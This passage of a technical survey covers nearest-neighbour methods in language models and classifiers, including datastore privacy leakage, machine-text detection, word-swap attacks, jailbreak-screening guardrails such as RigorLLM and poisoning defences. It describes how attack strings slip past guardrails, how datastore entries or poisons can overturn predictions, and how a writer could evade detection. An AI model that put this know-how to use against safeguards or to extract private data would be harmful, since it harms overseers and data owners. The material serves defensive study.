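If a small trained layer can supply half the benefit of retrieval, a defender who inspects the retrieved passages can't conclude from a drop in perplexity that they were good grounds for the prediction.

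### Rare words

Khandelwal and colleagues examined cases in which the neighbours did much better than the model, and found that most involved rare patterns such as names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. One passage described an early New Zealand rugby team and ended "Having made a significant impact on the". The next word was "development". The model gave it a probability of 0.124, and the neighbours gave it 0.998 because the datastore held a similar sentence about the team's captain. With λ at 0.25, the mixed probability is 0.34.

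Such examples were chosen because the method succeeded, so they cannot show how often it helps with rare words. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*. They re-split WikiText-103 so that the test set contained more rare words, and used GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The datastore reduced perplexity by 25 per cent on the original test set but only 9 per cent on the new one.

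They then compared the average probability that the neighbours assigned to the correct word with the average that the model assigned. The neighbours did worse than the model on words that appeared fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, and much worse on those that appeared fewer than 1,000 times. Words such as "FreeBSD" and "intoxicated" lost probability, while the common word "song" gained. Changing the number of neighbours or the temperature did not remove the pattern.

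The main problem was retrieval. Most rare words were missing from the 1,024 retrieved neighbours when they were the right answer. Their keys were thinly scattered among the keys of other words, and compression distorted them more than it distorted other keys. When a word has few entries in the datastore, even a perfect search can retrieve only those few. These results are averages, so striking individual successes like the rugby passage are still possible.

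In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) found a benefit for rare words in a different task. They gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which sentence each model gave a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The table shows the percentage of correct choices by GPT-2 XL, without and then with a datastore.

| Grammar tested | Sentences with common words | Sentences with rare words |
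|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 96 → 95 | 71 → 83 |
| Questions with words like "who" and "what" | 93 → 93 | 69 → 74 |
| Relative clauses | 89 → 95 | 41 → 70 |

The datastore helped most where the model was weakest, but sentences with rare words still scored lower in every test. A much smaller model, trained on the kind of language children hear, showed the same pattern.

The two findings are compatible. Nishida and colleagues tested whether the datastore could supply a particular rare word. In the grammar tests, it only had to favour a correct construction, and constructions can be common even when the words in them are rare. Liu and Kim found evidence for this explanation. For sentences with rare words, randomly chosen stored sentences with the same grammatical structure helped more than the most similar sentences without it. The set-ups also differed. Liu and Kim's main results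 used 16 neighbours, and using 1,024 gave worse results on every set of sentences with rare words.

A defender who hopes a datastore will make a model reliable on rare names or technical terms should test those terms separately, because average performance over all words could improve while performance on those terms gets worse.

### Reasoning and longer text

Models that predict the next word better usually do better on other tasks too, but when a datastore improves next-word prediction, the gain often doesn't carry over to those tasks. Geng and colleagues tested three models of similar size, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, with a general datastore of 610 million tokens and a mathematical one of 200 million. The datastores brought small, uneven gains on simple tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. On most tests that required reasoning, the models did better without a datastore.

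Many scores fell by less than a point, but some fell further. On school mathematics problems, Llama 2 scored 14.8 per cent alone, 13.5 with the mathematics textbooks and 12.1 with the general datastore. The textbooks contain worked theory and practice questions, so a lack of relevant material can't fully explain the drop.

One failure involved a question about an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. Wikipedia has both facts, but in separate passages. The lookup found actors from *Stargate SG-1* but could not check whether they had appeared in *Twin Peaks*. It matches the text so far with similar text, and a two-part question can closely resemble a passage that answers only one part.

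Geng and colleagues then removed the retrieval problem by ensuring that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Llama 3's score rose from 25 to 50 on questions that combine facts from two articles, and from 24 to 46 on simpler factual questions. On both sets, the perplexity of the correct answers fell from over 100 to below 10. Accuracy on a multiple-choice science test rose from 56 per cent to 96. The model can often pick the right answer from four options even when it would not write that answer unprompted.

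A datastore can also lower perplexity without improving long passages of text. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) tested a small GPT-2 model whose perplexity fell from 14.8 to 12.6 with a datastore. The model continued 5,000 passages from Wikipedia, with and without the datastore. Three professional editors and English teachers compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the model without the datastore 51 per cent of the time, though all three agreed on only 17 pairs. Automatic measures of quality didn't clearly favour either version, and the datastore didn't reduce the number of invented names.

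The datastore raised the probability of the correct word in only 42 per cent of cases. Perplexity can still fall because the mixture limits losses much more than gains. With λ at 0.25, the correct word loses a quarter of its probability if the neighbours give it none. If the model gives the word a probability of 0.10 and the neighbours give it a probability of 1, the mixture raises it to 0.325. One such gain outweighs four of those losses in the perplexity score. In generated text, a few much better words may not make up for slightly worse choices elsewhere.

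The predictions from the neighbours also became less certain as the passage grew longer, and did so faster than the model's own predictions. After the opening, the search has to use text that the model has written, which may resemble nothing in the datastore. A perplexity test does not reveal this problem because it always supplies the real preceding words.

### How much a datastore can correct

These experiments measured prediction, grammar, reasoning and writing on ordinary inputs, so their results don't show whether the method resists attack. Khandelwal and colleagues cite Deep k-Nearest Neighbors as a similar method and note that its aims included robustness, but they tested only prediction. However, the mixing formula does limit the datastore's effect on the model's predictions.

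Suppose an attacker has altered a prompt so that the model prefers a wrong word, and suppose that all the neighbours still hold the right one. The right word gains λ, and the model's own probabilities shrink by the factor 1 − λ. The right word wins only if

(model's probability for the wrong word) − (model's probability for the right word) < λ / (1 − λ).

When λ, the weight on the neighbours, is 0.25, unanimous neighbours can correct the model only if its probability for the wrong word exceeds its probability for the right word by less than one third. If the model gives the wrong word 0.70 and the right word 0.10, the mixture gives them 0.525 and 0.325, and the attack succeeds even though every neighbour has the right word. When λ is above 0.5, unanimous neighbours always correct the model, because the limit is then above 1 and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

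The same limit protects the model against bad neighbours. When λ is 0.25, an attacker who controls every retrieved entry, but not the model's own prediction, can't overturn a probability lead of more than a third. When λ is 0.65, the value that worked best for unfamiliar text, the attacker can make any word the top prediction. Raising λ so that the datastore can correct more of the model's errors therefore also lets bad entries change more of its correct predictions.

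In practice, the neighbours are unlikely to stay unanimous when the model's own prediction goes wrong, because the model also computes the embedding used for the search, and an altered prompt changes both. A test of kNN-LM as a defence would have to attack the final mixture and report how often the neighbours remained correct, since lower perplexity does not measure resistance to attack.

### Leaks from a private datastore

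A datastore lets a language model use confidential text without training its weights on that text. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), which introduced a different retrieval model called RETRO, proposed training the weights with a formal privacy guarantee and adding private data only through the retrieval database. It also warned that a model with access to stored text can copy it directly.

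Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, tested how much private data an attacker could extract. The data came from about 500,000 emails written by employees of the energy company Enron. The attacker could ask the system to complete a text and could see the perplexity of any text, but had no access to the weights or the datastore.

In one attack, the researchers prompted the system with phrases that often come before a phone number, email address or web address, ranked the completions by how likely they were to be memorised, and counted the real identifiers in the top 1,000. In the other, they tried to recover whole passages and counted close matches in the top 5,000.

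| System | Perplexity on emails | Identifiers recovered | Passages recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Model fine-tuned on the emails | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Public model with a datastore of emails | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned model with a datastore of emails | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a private datastore revealed seven more identifiers than fine-tuning did but 29 fewer passages, so keeping private text out of the weights gave no clear protection. They conclude that the datastore leaks more, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. Using the emails for both fine-tuning and the datastore leaked the most.

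Huang and colleagues replaced each identifier with a random public one of the same type, both in the datastore and in the fine-tuning text. The attack then recovered none, and perplexity rose only from 16.12 to 16.38. A setup with two encoders and a neutral marker in place of each identifier also leaked none, with a slightly lower perplexity of 16.24. One encoder, fine-tuned on the original emails, computed the stored keys, and the other, fine-tuned on cleaned emails, processed the prompts.

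The prompt encoder had to be the clean one because it also makes the model's own predictions. With the two encoders swapped, the attack still recovered 16 to 23 identifiers, even though the datastore no longer contained them.

Cleaning depends on recognising what is private, which is harder for a confidential business plan than for a phone number because the plan has no standard form. Replacing the emails in the datastore with public text reduced recovered passages only from 656 to 561, because the fine-tuned weights still held the emails. It also raised perplexity to 21.46, which is worse than using the fine-tuned model with no datastore. Another arrangement cut recovered passages to 54, but its perplexity of 31.57 was worse than the public model's.

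Increasing the number of neighbours both improved perplexity and reduced leakage, because each prediction then depended less on a few private entries. Increasing λ also improved perplexity but increased leakage. These results matter for defenders who rely on a secret datastore, as Dubey and colleagues recommend for images, because a system whose answers depend on stored text can reveal some of that text to anyone allowed to ask enough questions.

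### Detecting machine-written text

kNNProxy uses the mixture for forensic work. Many detectors of machine-written text run a suspicious passage through a language model and check how predictable each word is, since a model tends to choose words that it considers probable. The check works best with the model that wrote the passage, but an investigator rarely knows which model that was and has to use a substitute, or proxy.

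*kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a proxy language model resemble the suspected source model by giving it a datastore of text that the source model wrote. The method mixes the neighbours' probabilities with the proxy's at every word and passes the result to an existing detector. It doesn't require retraining the proxy or access to the source model's probabilities.

One example compares a person's and GPT-4's answers to a question about health care in Kenya. The score is the average logarithm of the word probabilities, so a higher score means more predictable text. The proxy alone gave the human answer −2.66 and GPT-4's answer −2.71, which made the human answer look slightly more like a machine's. With the datastore, the human answer scored −3.35 and GPT-4's scored −2.99, so GPT-4's answer was correctly rated as more predictable, and by a wider margin.

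The main test used 900 human texts and 3,600 texts from eight commercial models, with a datastore built from GPT-4's replies to users. A detector called Binoculars had an average AUROC of 97.4 per cent with its usual proxy models and 99.0 per cent with the datastore added. An earlier method that fine-tunes the proxy reached 86.6 per cent with the same detector, though that method used a different proxy model.

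Besides using a datastore, kNNProxy limits how far a single very improbable word can lower a passage's score, and this accounts for part of its performance. In a separate test of the components, moving most of the weight from the proxy to the neighbours raised AUROC from 81.0 to 90.5 per cent. Adjusting the settings for each word raised it to 91.1, and adding the limit on improbable words raised it to 94.3. The best fixed setting gave the neighbours 90 per cent of the weight, compared with 25 per cent in the original kNN-LM on Wikipedia. A detector can give them this much weight because it doesn't have to write good text.

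A theorem accompanies the method. Let L measure how quickly the source model's predictions change from one embedding to another, r the weighted average distance to the neighbours, V the number of words in the vocabulary, and k_eff the effective number of neighbours once their unequal weights are taken into account. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total difference between the source's probabilities and the neighbours' is at most

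L · r + V · √(ln(2V/δ) / (2 · k_eff)).

The formula correctly suggests that neighbours are most useful when they are close and no small group of them dominates. But it gives no useful guarantee for realistic numbers. With 50,000 words, 1,024 equally weighted neighbours and δ at 0.05, the second term alone is over 4,000, while the total difference between two sets of probabilities can never exceed 2. Wong and colleagues use the formula only as a guide for choosing the settings at each word.

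On DetectRL, a benchmark that includes machine-written texts disguised by special prompts, paraphrasing or small edits, the method reached an AUROC above 99.8 per cent with a datastore drawn from the benchmark's own training texts. The harder test used a datastore from one source model to detect text from another. The average F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are machine-written with the share of machine-written texts that are flagged, rose from 0.74 to 0.91. For text from Claude Instant, however, F1 was only 0.68 to 0.76, depending on the datastore.

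Separate datastores can also help identify which model wrote a text. The researchers built one for each of four models and attributed each text to the model whose datastore made it most probable. This was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The method works only if the model that wrote the text is among the candidates, and each new model needs its own datastore.

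DetectRL fixed its disguises in advance, and none targeted the datastore. A writer who knew the method could collect text from the same source model, build a similar datastore, and keep rewriting a passage until its words looked improbable enough to pass as human.

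## Classifying text and screening prompts by their neighbours

Attacks on text classifiers swap whole words or add typing errors, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount as they can a pixel. For example, replacing "dull" with "slow" in a film review may fool the classifier, even though a reader would still recognise the review as bad. Neighbour methods have raised accuracy under such attacks, and developers now also use them to screen prompts sent to chatbots. In both uses, much of the benefit may come from the encoder.

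### Word swaps and KNN-BERT

A common text classifier consists of BERT, a language encoder from 2018, and a linear layer that turns its embeddings into class scores. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *KNN-BERT*, add a vote among the training texts with the most similar embeddings:

s = (1 − φ) · softmax(F(q)) + φ · kNN(q)

Here q is the new text's embedding, F is the linear layer and φ is the weight on the vote. The formula has the same form as kNN-LM's, but it mixes class probabilities instead of word probabilities.

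Li and colleagues also retrain BERT with a contrastive method. For a text with embedding q and another text of the same class with embedding k₊, training reduces

−log [ e^(q·k₊/τ) / (e^(q·k₊/τ) + sum of e^(q·k₋/τ)) ],

where the sum runs over texts k₋ from other classes and the temperature τ is 0.07. The embeddings have length 1, so q·k is their cosine similarity. Suppose there is only one text from another class. If the similarities are 0.9 for the same class and 0.8 for the other, the fraction in brackets is 0.81, and training can still improve it. If the other text's similarity is only 0.2, the fraction is above 0.9999 and training leaves the pair almost alone. Most of the effort therefore goes into separating texts that the encoder might confuse.

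For each text, the method uses only the most similar and least similar texts of the same class. Pulling the similar texts together tightens the cluster, and pulling the dissimilar ones together brings in outliers. Li and colleagues warn that pulling every pair together could destroy differences in meaning unrelated to the class.

They tested the result on IMDB film reviews and AG's News articles. The TextFooler attack replaces words with others that have similar embeddings, and BERT-Attack uses BERT to suggest replacements that fit the context. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

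| Classifier | IMDB, no attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack | News, no attack | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 93.7 | 24.7 | 17.3 | 88.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 |
| KNN-BERT, φ = 0.5 | 94.3 | 44.7 | 25.7 | 90.6 | 22.7 | 37.3 |
| KNN-BERT, φ = 1.0 | 94.3 | 52.7 | 30.0 | 90.3 | 47.7 | 42.7 |

On film reviews, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 24.7 to 52.7 per cent, but the vote didn't produce all of that gain, because the encoder changed too. The two KNN-BERT versions both use contrastive training but give the vote different weights. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1.0 added 8.0 of the 28.0 points. The other 20.0 came from retraining and the half-weight vote combined. On news articles under TextFooler, raising the weight added 25.0 of the 25.7 points gained.

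A test with φ = 0 would have separated the two effects, because it would use the retrained encoder without any vote. Li and colleagues trained a similar classifier, with contrastive training and only a linear layer, which scored 93.5 per cent on ordinary film reviews, but they did not report how it performed under attack.

### Does the vote resist the attack or hide the score?

TextFooler and BERT-Attack work by trial and error, keeping the replacements that most lower the classifier's score for the correct class. Almost any change to the text alters a linear layer's score, but a vote among ten neighbours moves only in steps of 0.1. A replacement may bring the text closer to the wrong class while all ten neighbours still have the correct label. The score then stays at 1.0, so the search doesn't register the progress and may fail where a search with more information could have succeeded.

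With φ at 0.5, the search can still follow the linear layer's detailed score. If coarse votes mislead the search, accuracy under attack should therefore be higher at φ = 1.0 than at 0.5, and Li and colleagues found that it was. But their own explanation predicts the same result. They argue that the linear layer is not robust even after contrastive training, and that tight, well-separated clusters make it harder to move a text into another class.

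One way to separate the explanations is to build altered reviews by attacking the φ = 0.5 version, then test them on the φ = 1.0 version. Another is to guide the search by the distance to stored texts of each class, which changes smoothly even when the vote does not. If accuracy fell well below 52.7 per cent in either test, the coarse score would account for some of the apparent protection. Li and colleagues attacked each version only through its own output, so the 52.7 per cent is best read as a result against the two search methods they used.

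### Comparing a language model's outputs

A large language model can classify text without further training if the prompt contains a few labelled examples followed by the new text. This is called in-context learning. The answer can depend heavily on which examples the prompt includes, and the model may favour one label regardless of the text. Prompt length is also limited. GPT-2 accepts 1,024 tokens, enough for about three news articles per category.

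Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *kNN Prompting*, put a few labelled examples in the prompt and use the rest to build a datastore. They add each remaining example to the end of the prompt in turn, and store the model's probabilities for every possible next word. A new text goes through the same process and takes the majority label of the three stored examples with the most similar probabilities. The measure of similarity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions:

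D(p‖q) = sum over all words v of p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v))

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the datastore holds one positive and one negative review.

| Review | "great" | "fine" | "awful" | Divergence of the new review from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – |
| Stored, positive | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Stored, negative | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The model's top word is "great" for all three reviews, so ordinary in-context learning would label them all positive. The comparison correctly places the new review closer to the negative one, because the model's bias affects the new and stored reviews alike. The less likely words are useful here, and Xu and colleagues found the same on real tasks. With 32 examples per class, using only the probabilities of the label words lowered average accuracy from 79.6 to 72.4 per cent.

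They repeated each test with ten random seeds. The table shows GPT-2 XL's accuracy on six tasks and the average of the six standard deviations.

| Examples per class | In-context accuracy | Variation | kNN accuracy | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.2 | 8.0 | 66.6 | 15.1 |
| 8 | 63.3 | 9.0 | 77.1 | 6.6 |
| 32 | 66.2 | 8.1 | 79.6 | 4.2 |

The neighbour method was more accurate on average at every size, but it was more stable only with enough stored examples. With two examples per class, one goes into the prompt and only one is left for the datastore, so one unusual text can spoil the result. On MPQA, a collection of short opinion phrases, the method was less accurate than in-context learning, scoring 69.3 per cent against 77.4 with 32 examples per class.

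### Retrieved examples in the prompt

The neighbours can also go into the prompt, and the language model then classifies the text. *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024) compares this with in-context learning and kNN prompting, using Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. It reports the attack success rate, the share of ordinary accuracy that an attack removes. If accuracy falls from 80 per cent to 40, the rate is 50 per cent.

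The table gives average rates over six tasks. The first column of results combines three attacks that alter the input with typing errors or replacement words.

| Method | Input altered | Text of the examples altered | Labels of the examples swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples in the prompt | 59.0 | 24.1 | 88.8 |
| kNN prompting | 56.6 | 77.2 | 65.2 |
| Nearest examples in the prompt | 54.1 | 31.3 | 88.9 |

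Choosing the nearest examples improved resistance to altered inputs by 4.9 points with the best of three search methods. Yu and colleagues suggest that related examples give the model context that offsets the altered words. The same reliance on context made the model more vulnerable when an attacker altered the text of the examples. Results for swapped labels were less consistent. In a second version of that attack, the nearest examples did better than random ones (53 to 56 per cent, compared with 60 for random examples).

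kNN prompting did far worse than the other methods when the text of the examples changed. A likely reason is that the stored distributions came from a prompt with the original examples. Altering those examples shifts the new text's distribution but leaves the stored ones where they were, so the comparison no longer cancels the model's bias. The size of the effect is surprising, because the neighbours had a weight of only 0.2. This attack didn't transfer between models, whereas most of the others kept success rates of 15 to 40 per cent on models of similar size.

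Yu and colleagues then built a defence called DARD, which adds altered examples to the datastore with their correct labels. They attacked training examples from RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and kept the 16,206 altered versions that fooled the model. They allowed only one version of each example in a prompt, because without this limit the prompt filled with near-copies and accuracy fell.

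| Defence on RTE | Accuracy, no attack | Success rate without altered examples | Success rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARD, BM25 search | 74.4 | 74.1 | 63.0 |
| DARD, SBERT search | 72.2 | 88.2 | 58.5 |
| DARD, Instructor search | 71.3 | 82.5 | 71.7 |

BM25 matches words, while SBERT and Instructor match embeddings. The paper's headline reduction of 15 per cent compares DARD using SBERT with an undefended system using BM25. When both systems use the same search method, the reductions range from 11 to 30 points.

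Attacks on an adversarially trained model succeeded 60.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than against the best DARD version. But the model was more accurate on ordinary inputs, at 77.2 per cent, so it answered about 30.5 per cent of attacked questions correctly, compared with 29.9 per cent for DARD. Both figures are below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. The test also favoured DARD, because Yu and colleagues chose which training examples to alter by looking up the neighbours of the test questions, and the defence faced the same three attacks that had produced its altered examples.

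The idea has also worked outside language. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, studied models that use labelled rows of data to make predictions about another row. On credit applications, gradually replacing the labelled rows with altered ones raised accuracy under attack from 9.9 to 41.2 per cent without changing the model's weights. An adversarially trained model built for this kind of data reached 81.5 per cent.

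### Screening prompts with RigorLLM

A guardrail is a separate check on what goes into or comes out of a chatbot. Some guardrails, such as OpenAI's moderation service, are classifiers trained on fixed categories of harmful text. Others, such as Llama Guard, are language models that judge whether a text is safe. A neighbour filter compares the prompt with stored examples, and a developer can combine it with either kind of guardrail.

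Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RigorLLM*, combined a neighbour vote with Llama Guard's verdict. They reason that an attack string attached to a harmful request may confuse a model without changing what the request means, so the embedding should stay near those of similar requests. The system works as follows:

1. It stores the embeddings of harmful and harmless texts, including 330 harmful instructions and 1,080 harmless questions from public collections.
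2. It fills gaps among the harmful examples with artificial ones. An algorithm takes small, partly random steps towards sequences that resemble a harmful category and read fluently, and stores their embeddings without turning them into readable text.
3. It adds a fixed string to each new prompt, optimised in advance to counter attack strings, and asks a language model for paraphrases and summaries.
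4. It averages the neighbours' probabilities over all these versions, does the same for Llama Guard's, and mixes the two averages with a fixed weight.

Yuan and colleagues removed one component at a time. The table shows each version's F1 on ordinary moderation examples and the share of 100 harmful requests it detected under four attacks.

| Version | F1, ordinary text | Attacked requests detected |
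|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 0.738 | 65–79% |
| RigorLLM without the neighbour vote | 0.765 | 72–81% |
| RigorLLM without Llama Guard's verdict | 0.731 | 99–100% |
| RigorLLM without paraphrases and summaries | 0.723 | 99–100% |
| RigorLLM without the added string | 0.784 | 96–100% |
| Full RigorLLM | 0.791 | 99–100% |

The neighbour vote accounts for most of the improvement under attack, and on its own it detected as many attacked requests as the full system. It adds only 0.06 seconds to a total of 1.02 seconds per prompt. But the embeddings come from inside Llama Guard, a model already fine-tuned for moderation, so the vote still relies on much of that training even without Llama Guard's verdict. The result therefore doesn't show that a general-purpose encoder would do as well.

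The attack test has a more serious gap, because it contained only harmful requests. A filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 100 per cent. To rule this out, Yuan and colleagues would have needed harmless requests with the same attack strings attached. An odd string can evidently raise a score by itself. At an unusually low threshold, Perspective, an automated toxicity classifier, flagged 38 per cent of the harmful requests as written and 72 per cent with one of the attack strings added.

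The attack strings had also been optimised against other language models, not against RigorLLM, and Yuan and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

How a system uses its neighbours can also matter. In one reported case, a different guardrail retrieved stored examples that correctly identified a request for misinformation, but it put them into a language model's prompt instead of counting their votes. The attack string still led the model to misclassify the request.

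### Prototypes and the encoder behind them

To build its prototypes, the filter in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* groups harmful and harmless prompts separately, with 4 to 12 clusters for each, and keeps only the cluster centres. If d_h is the cosine distance to the nearest harmful centre and d_b the distance to the nearest harmless one, the harmfulness score is

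e^(−d_h/T) / (e^(−d_h/T) + e^(−d_b/T)).

With distances of 0.2 and 0.5 and a temperature T of 0.1, the score is 0.95. On WildGuardMix, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests and harmless ones, this rule was 94.13 per cent accurate and a trained classifier was 94.43 per cent accurate. Both used an encoder fine-tuned for that collection.

Fine-tuning raised the prototype rule's accuracy by 14.81 points, so its accuracy with the original encoder was about 79.3 per cent. The classifier gained at most 12.59 points on any collection, so it must have led the prototype rule on WildGuardMix by at least 2.5 points before fine-tuning. A team with a frozen encoder can therefore expect the prototype rule's accuracy to be closer to 79 per cent than 94, and may do better with a small trained classifier.

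The prototype rule needs fewer labelled examples. On WildGuardMix, it used 15,846 for fine-tuning, clustering and setting thresholds, while the classifier used another 36,000.

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) goes further in avoiding training. It stores just 50 safe and unsafe prompts and uses an off-the-shelf language model as the encoder. The filter searches for neighbours at several of the model's layers and combines the result with a score from text embeddings. Its 50 stored prompts can't represent many topics.

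### False alarms

On WildGuardMix, the prototype rule wrongly flagged 5.0 per cent of harmless prompts and missed 6.6 per cent of harmful ones. About half of the prompts in that test set were harmful. If the error rates stayed the same but only 1 per cent of a service's prompts were harmful, about five in six flagged prompts would be harmless.

Some harmless prompts cause false alarms because they share vocabulary with harmful ones. A nurse asking about overdoses, for example, uses many of the same words as someone planning to cause one. The prototype study tested this with 160 conversations that contained harmful or toxic words but had harmless aims. When the filter judged each message alone, it flagged 75 per cent of these conversations at some point. When it also read all the user's earlier messages, it flagged 45 per cent. For conversations that were harmless in both wording and aim,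 false alarms fell from 29 per cent to zero.

Long conversations create more opportunities for error, because one flagged message blocks the whole exchange. A threshold chosen for single prompts may therefore be too strict for conversations. In this test, the trained classifier flagged every conversation at a threshold set on complete prompts, while the prototype rule was 89 per cent accurate. But at an earlier stage of encoder training the classifier was more accurate, at 88 per cent against 83, so the test doesn't establish that prototypes suit conversations better.

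### Harmful requests unlike anything stored

A filter that compares prompts with known harmful ones can miss a new kind of request. The prototype study measured this by building a filter from one collection and testing it on another. Across ten pairings without shared prompts, prototypes averaged about 68 per cent accuracy and the classifier 66. Prototypes built from BeaverTails, a collection of questions with their answers, missed 58 per cent of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised prompts.

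The defender could instead flag anything far from the stored harmless prompts. This might catch new harmful requests, but it would also flag harmless questions on new topics. Sending unfamiliar prompts to a slower check is less disruptive than refusing them, as long as there aren't too many.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for new attack methods in a stream of prompts instead of judging each prompt alone. They measure the Mahalanobis distance from each prompt's embedding in the protected model to the average embedding for each known attack method. They then compute a conformal p-value, which is the share of that method's calibration prompts that lie at least as far from the average.

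The detector measures evidence against each known method as −ln p, so a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.69 and one of 0.05 gives 3.0. It averages this evidence over the last ten prompts for each method, and raises an alarm if the lowest average stays above a threshold for three steps in a row. A stream therefore has to look unlike every known method to cause an alarm. A switch from one known method to another should rarely cause one, except while the ten prompts contain a mixture of the two.

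Qian and colleagues used eleven attack methods, treating each in turn as unknown. Their ten-prompt detector recognised 45.8 per cent of the switches to an unknown method, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream recognised 64.8 per cent. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method.

The detector performed poorly on unknown methods that resembled a known one. Across the eleven methods, the detection rate correlated at 0.98 with the gap between the unknown method and its nearest known neighbour. The correlation is this high partly because Qian and colleagues measured the gap with the same p-values and threshold that the detector uses. They also prove that no detector using only these p-values can tell a new method from a known one if both methods' p-values have the same distribution.

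A detector's failure to recognise an attack method as new matters less if the existing guardrail already stops it. Qian and colleagues therefore tested their detectors alongside two guardrails, sending every prompt to a stricter review after an alarm. One guardrail was MTK, the filter that tracks how a prompt's harmless neighbours change rank between layers. On its own, MTK stopped 39.7 per cent of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding the ten-prompt detector raised this to 47.1 per cent, and adding the cumulative version instead raised it to 49.7 per cent. The extra reviews covered 8.0 and 10.9 per cent of the prompts respectively.

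Those gains assume that the stricter review always prevents the harmful answer. The streams also contained only attack prompts, while a chatbot's real traffic is mostly ordinary questions, which would look unlike every known attack method. A service would need to separate suspected attacks from ordinary prompts before using the detector, and any attack that this first filter missed would never reach the detector.

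## Guarding against poisoned examples

A poisoning attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from or looks up, so that the system later misjudges an input. A nearest-neighbour defence gives the attacker three targets. Poison in the encoder's pre-training data affects the weights before the defender downloads them. Poison in the fine-tuning data affects the weights during the defender's own training. Poison in the datastore changes only which neighbours a search returns.

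### Filtering the fine-tuning data

Teams often collect fine-tuning images from the web. In a clean-label attack, the attacker posts slightly altered pictures that still look normal, so labellers give them the correct labels. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested a neighbour filter against two such attacks.

In the first, called feature collision, the attacker wants the system to classify a particular photograph of an aeroplane as a frog. The attacker starts from a frog picture b and looks for an altered version x that minimises

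‖E(x) − E(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where E is the encoder, t is the aeroplane photograph and β sets how closely x must resemble b. The result looks like a frog but has an embedding close to the aeroplane's. When the network learns to call it a frog, the boundary between the classes shifts and the aeroplane ends up on the wrong side. The second attack, convex polytope, surrounds the aeroplane's embedding with several poisons, which works better when the attacker doesn't know the exact network.

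In both attacks, examples labelled "frog" have embeddings among those of aeroplanes. To find this mismatch, the Deep k-NN filter embeds every training example at the layer just before the class scores and finds its k nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. It removes the example if its label is not the most common one among those neighbours. The filter is different from the similarly named Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which is applied to new inputs and uses every layer.

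If k is too small, the filter can miss poisons that are clustered together. Suppose five poisons labelled "frog" lie close together among aeroplanes. With k = 3, a poison's neighbours may all be other poisons, so the filter keeps it. With k = 11, at most four neighbours can be poisons, so the other seven outvote them if they are all aeroplanes. In general, k should be more than twice the number of poisons.

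The defender doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the size of the largest class. Larger values remove more good images, and accuracy dropped sharply once k exceeded four times the class size. The filter also worked less well when the aeroplane class had fewer than about 70 per cent as many images as the others. Copying images in the small classes until all classes were the same size largely solved this problem.

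The table shows results on CIFAR-10. The alternative filter removes the images furthest from their class's average embedding.

| Attack | Filter | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN, k = 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Feature collision | Distance from average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Convex polytope | Deep k-NN, k = 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
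| Convex polytope | Distance from average | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |

The convex polytope test used eight network designs, fine-tuned on 500 images that included five poisons. The filter removed the five poisons along with 4.3 per cent of the good images, or about 21. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 93.9 per cent. Adversarial training stopped 98.6 per cent of the attacks but lowered that accuracy to 85.2 per cent.

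The filter embeds and searches the examples without any training, but the defender must then fine-tune the network on those that remain. A team that discovers the poison after fine-tuning has to fine-tune again. The same rule can clean a datastore without any training, because the defender only has to delete entries.

The search can also be slow. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), retraining a network's last layer took 8 minutes without a defence and about three and a half hours with Deep k-NN. Much of that delay may come from the implementation. At the search speed Nakata and colleagues measured on ImageNet, looking up neighbours for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about five seconds.

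### Poisons that pass the filter

An attacker can defeat a fixed k by adding more poisons. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) introduced a stronger attack, which places the target's embedding near the centre of the poisons, and tested it against the filter with 50 fine-tuning images per class. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent.

| Neighbours | 5 poisons | 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.5 | 57.8 |
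| k = 1 | 20.5 | 49.3 |
| k = 10 | 0 | 26.5 |
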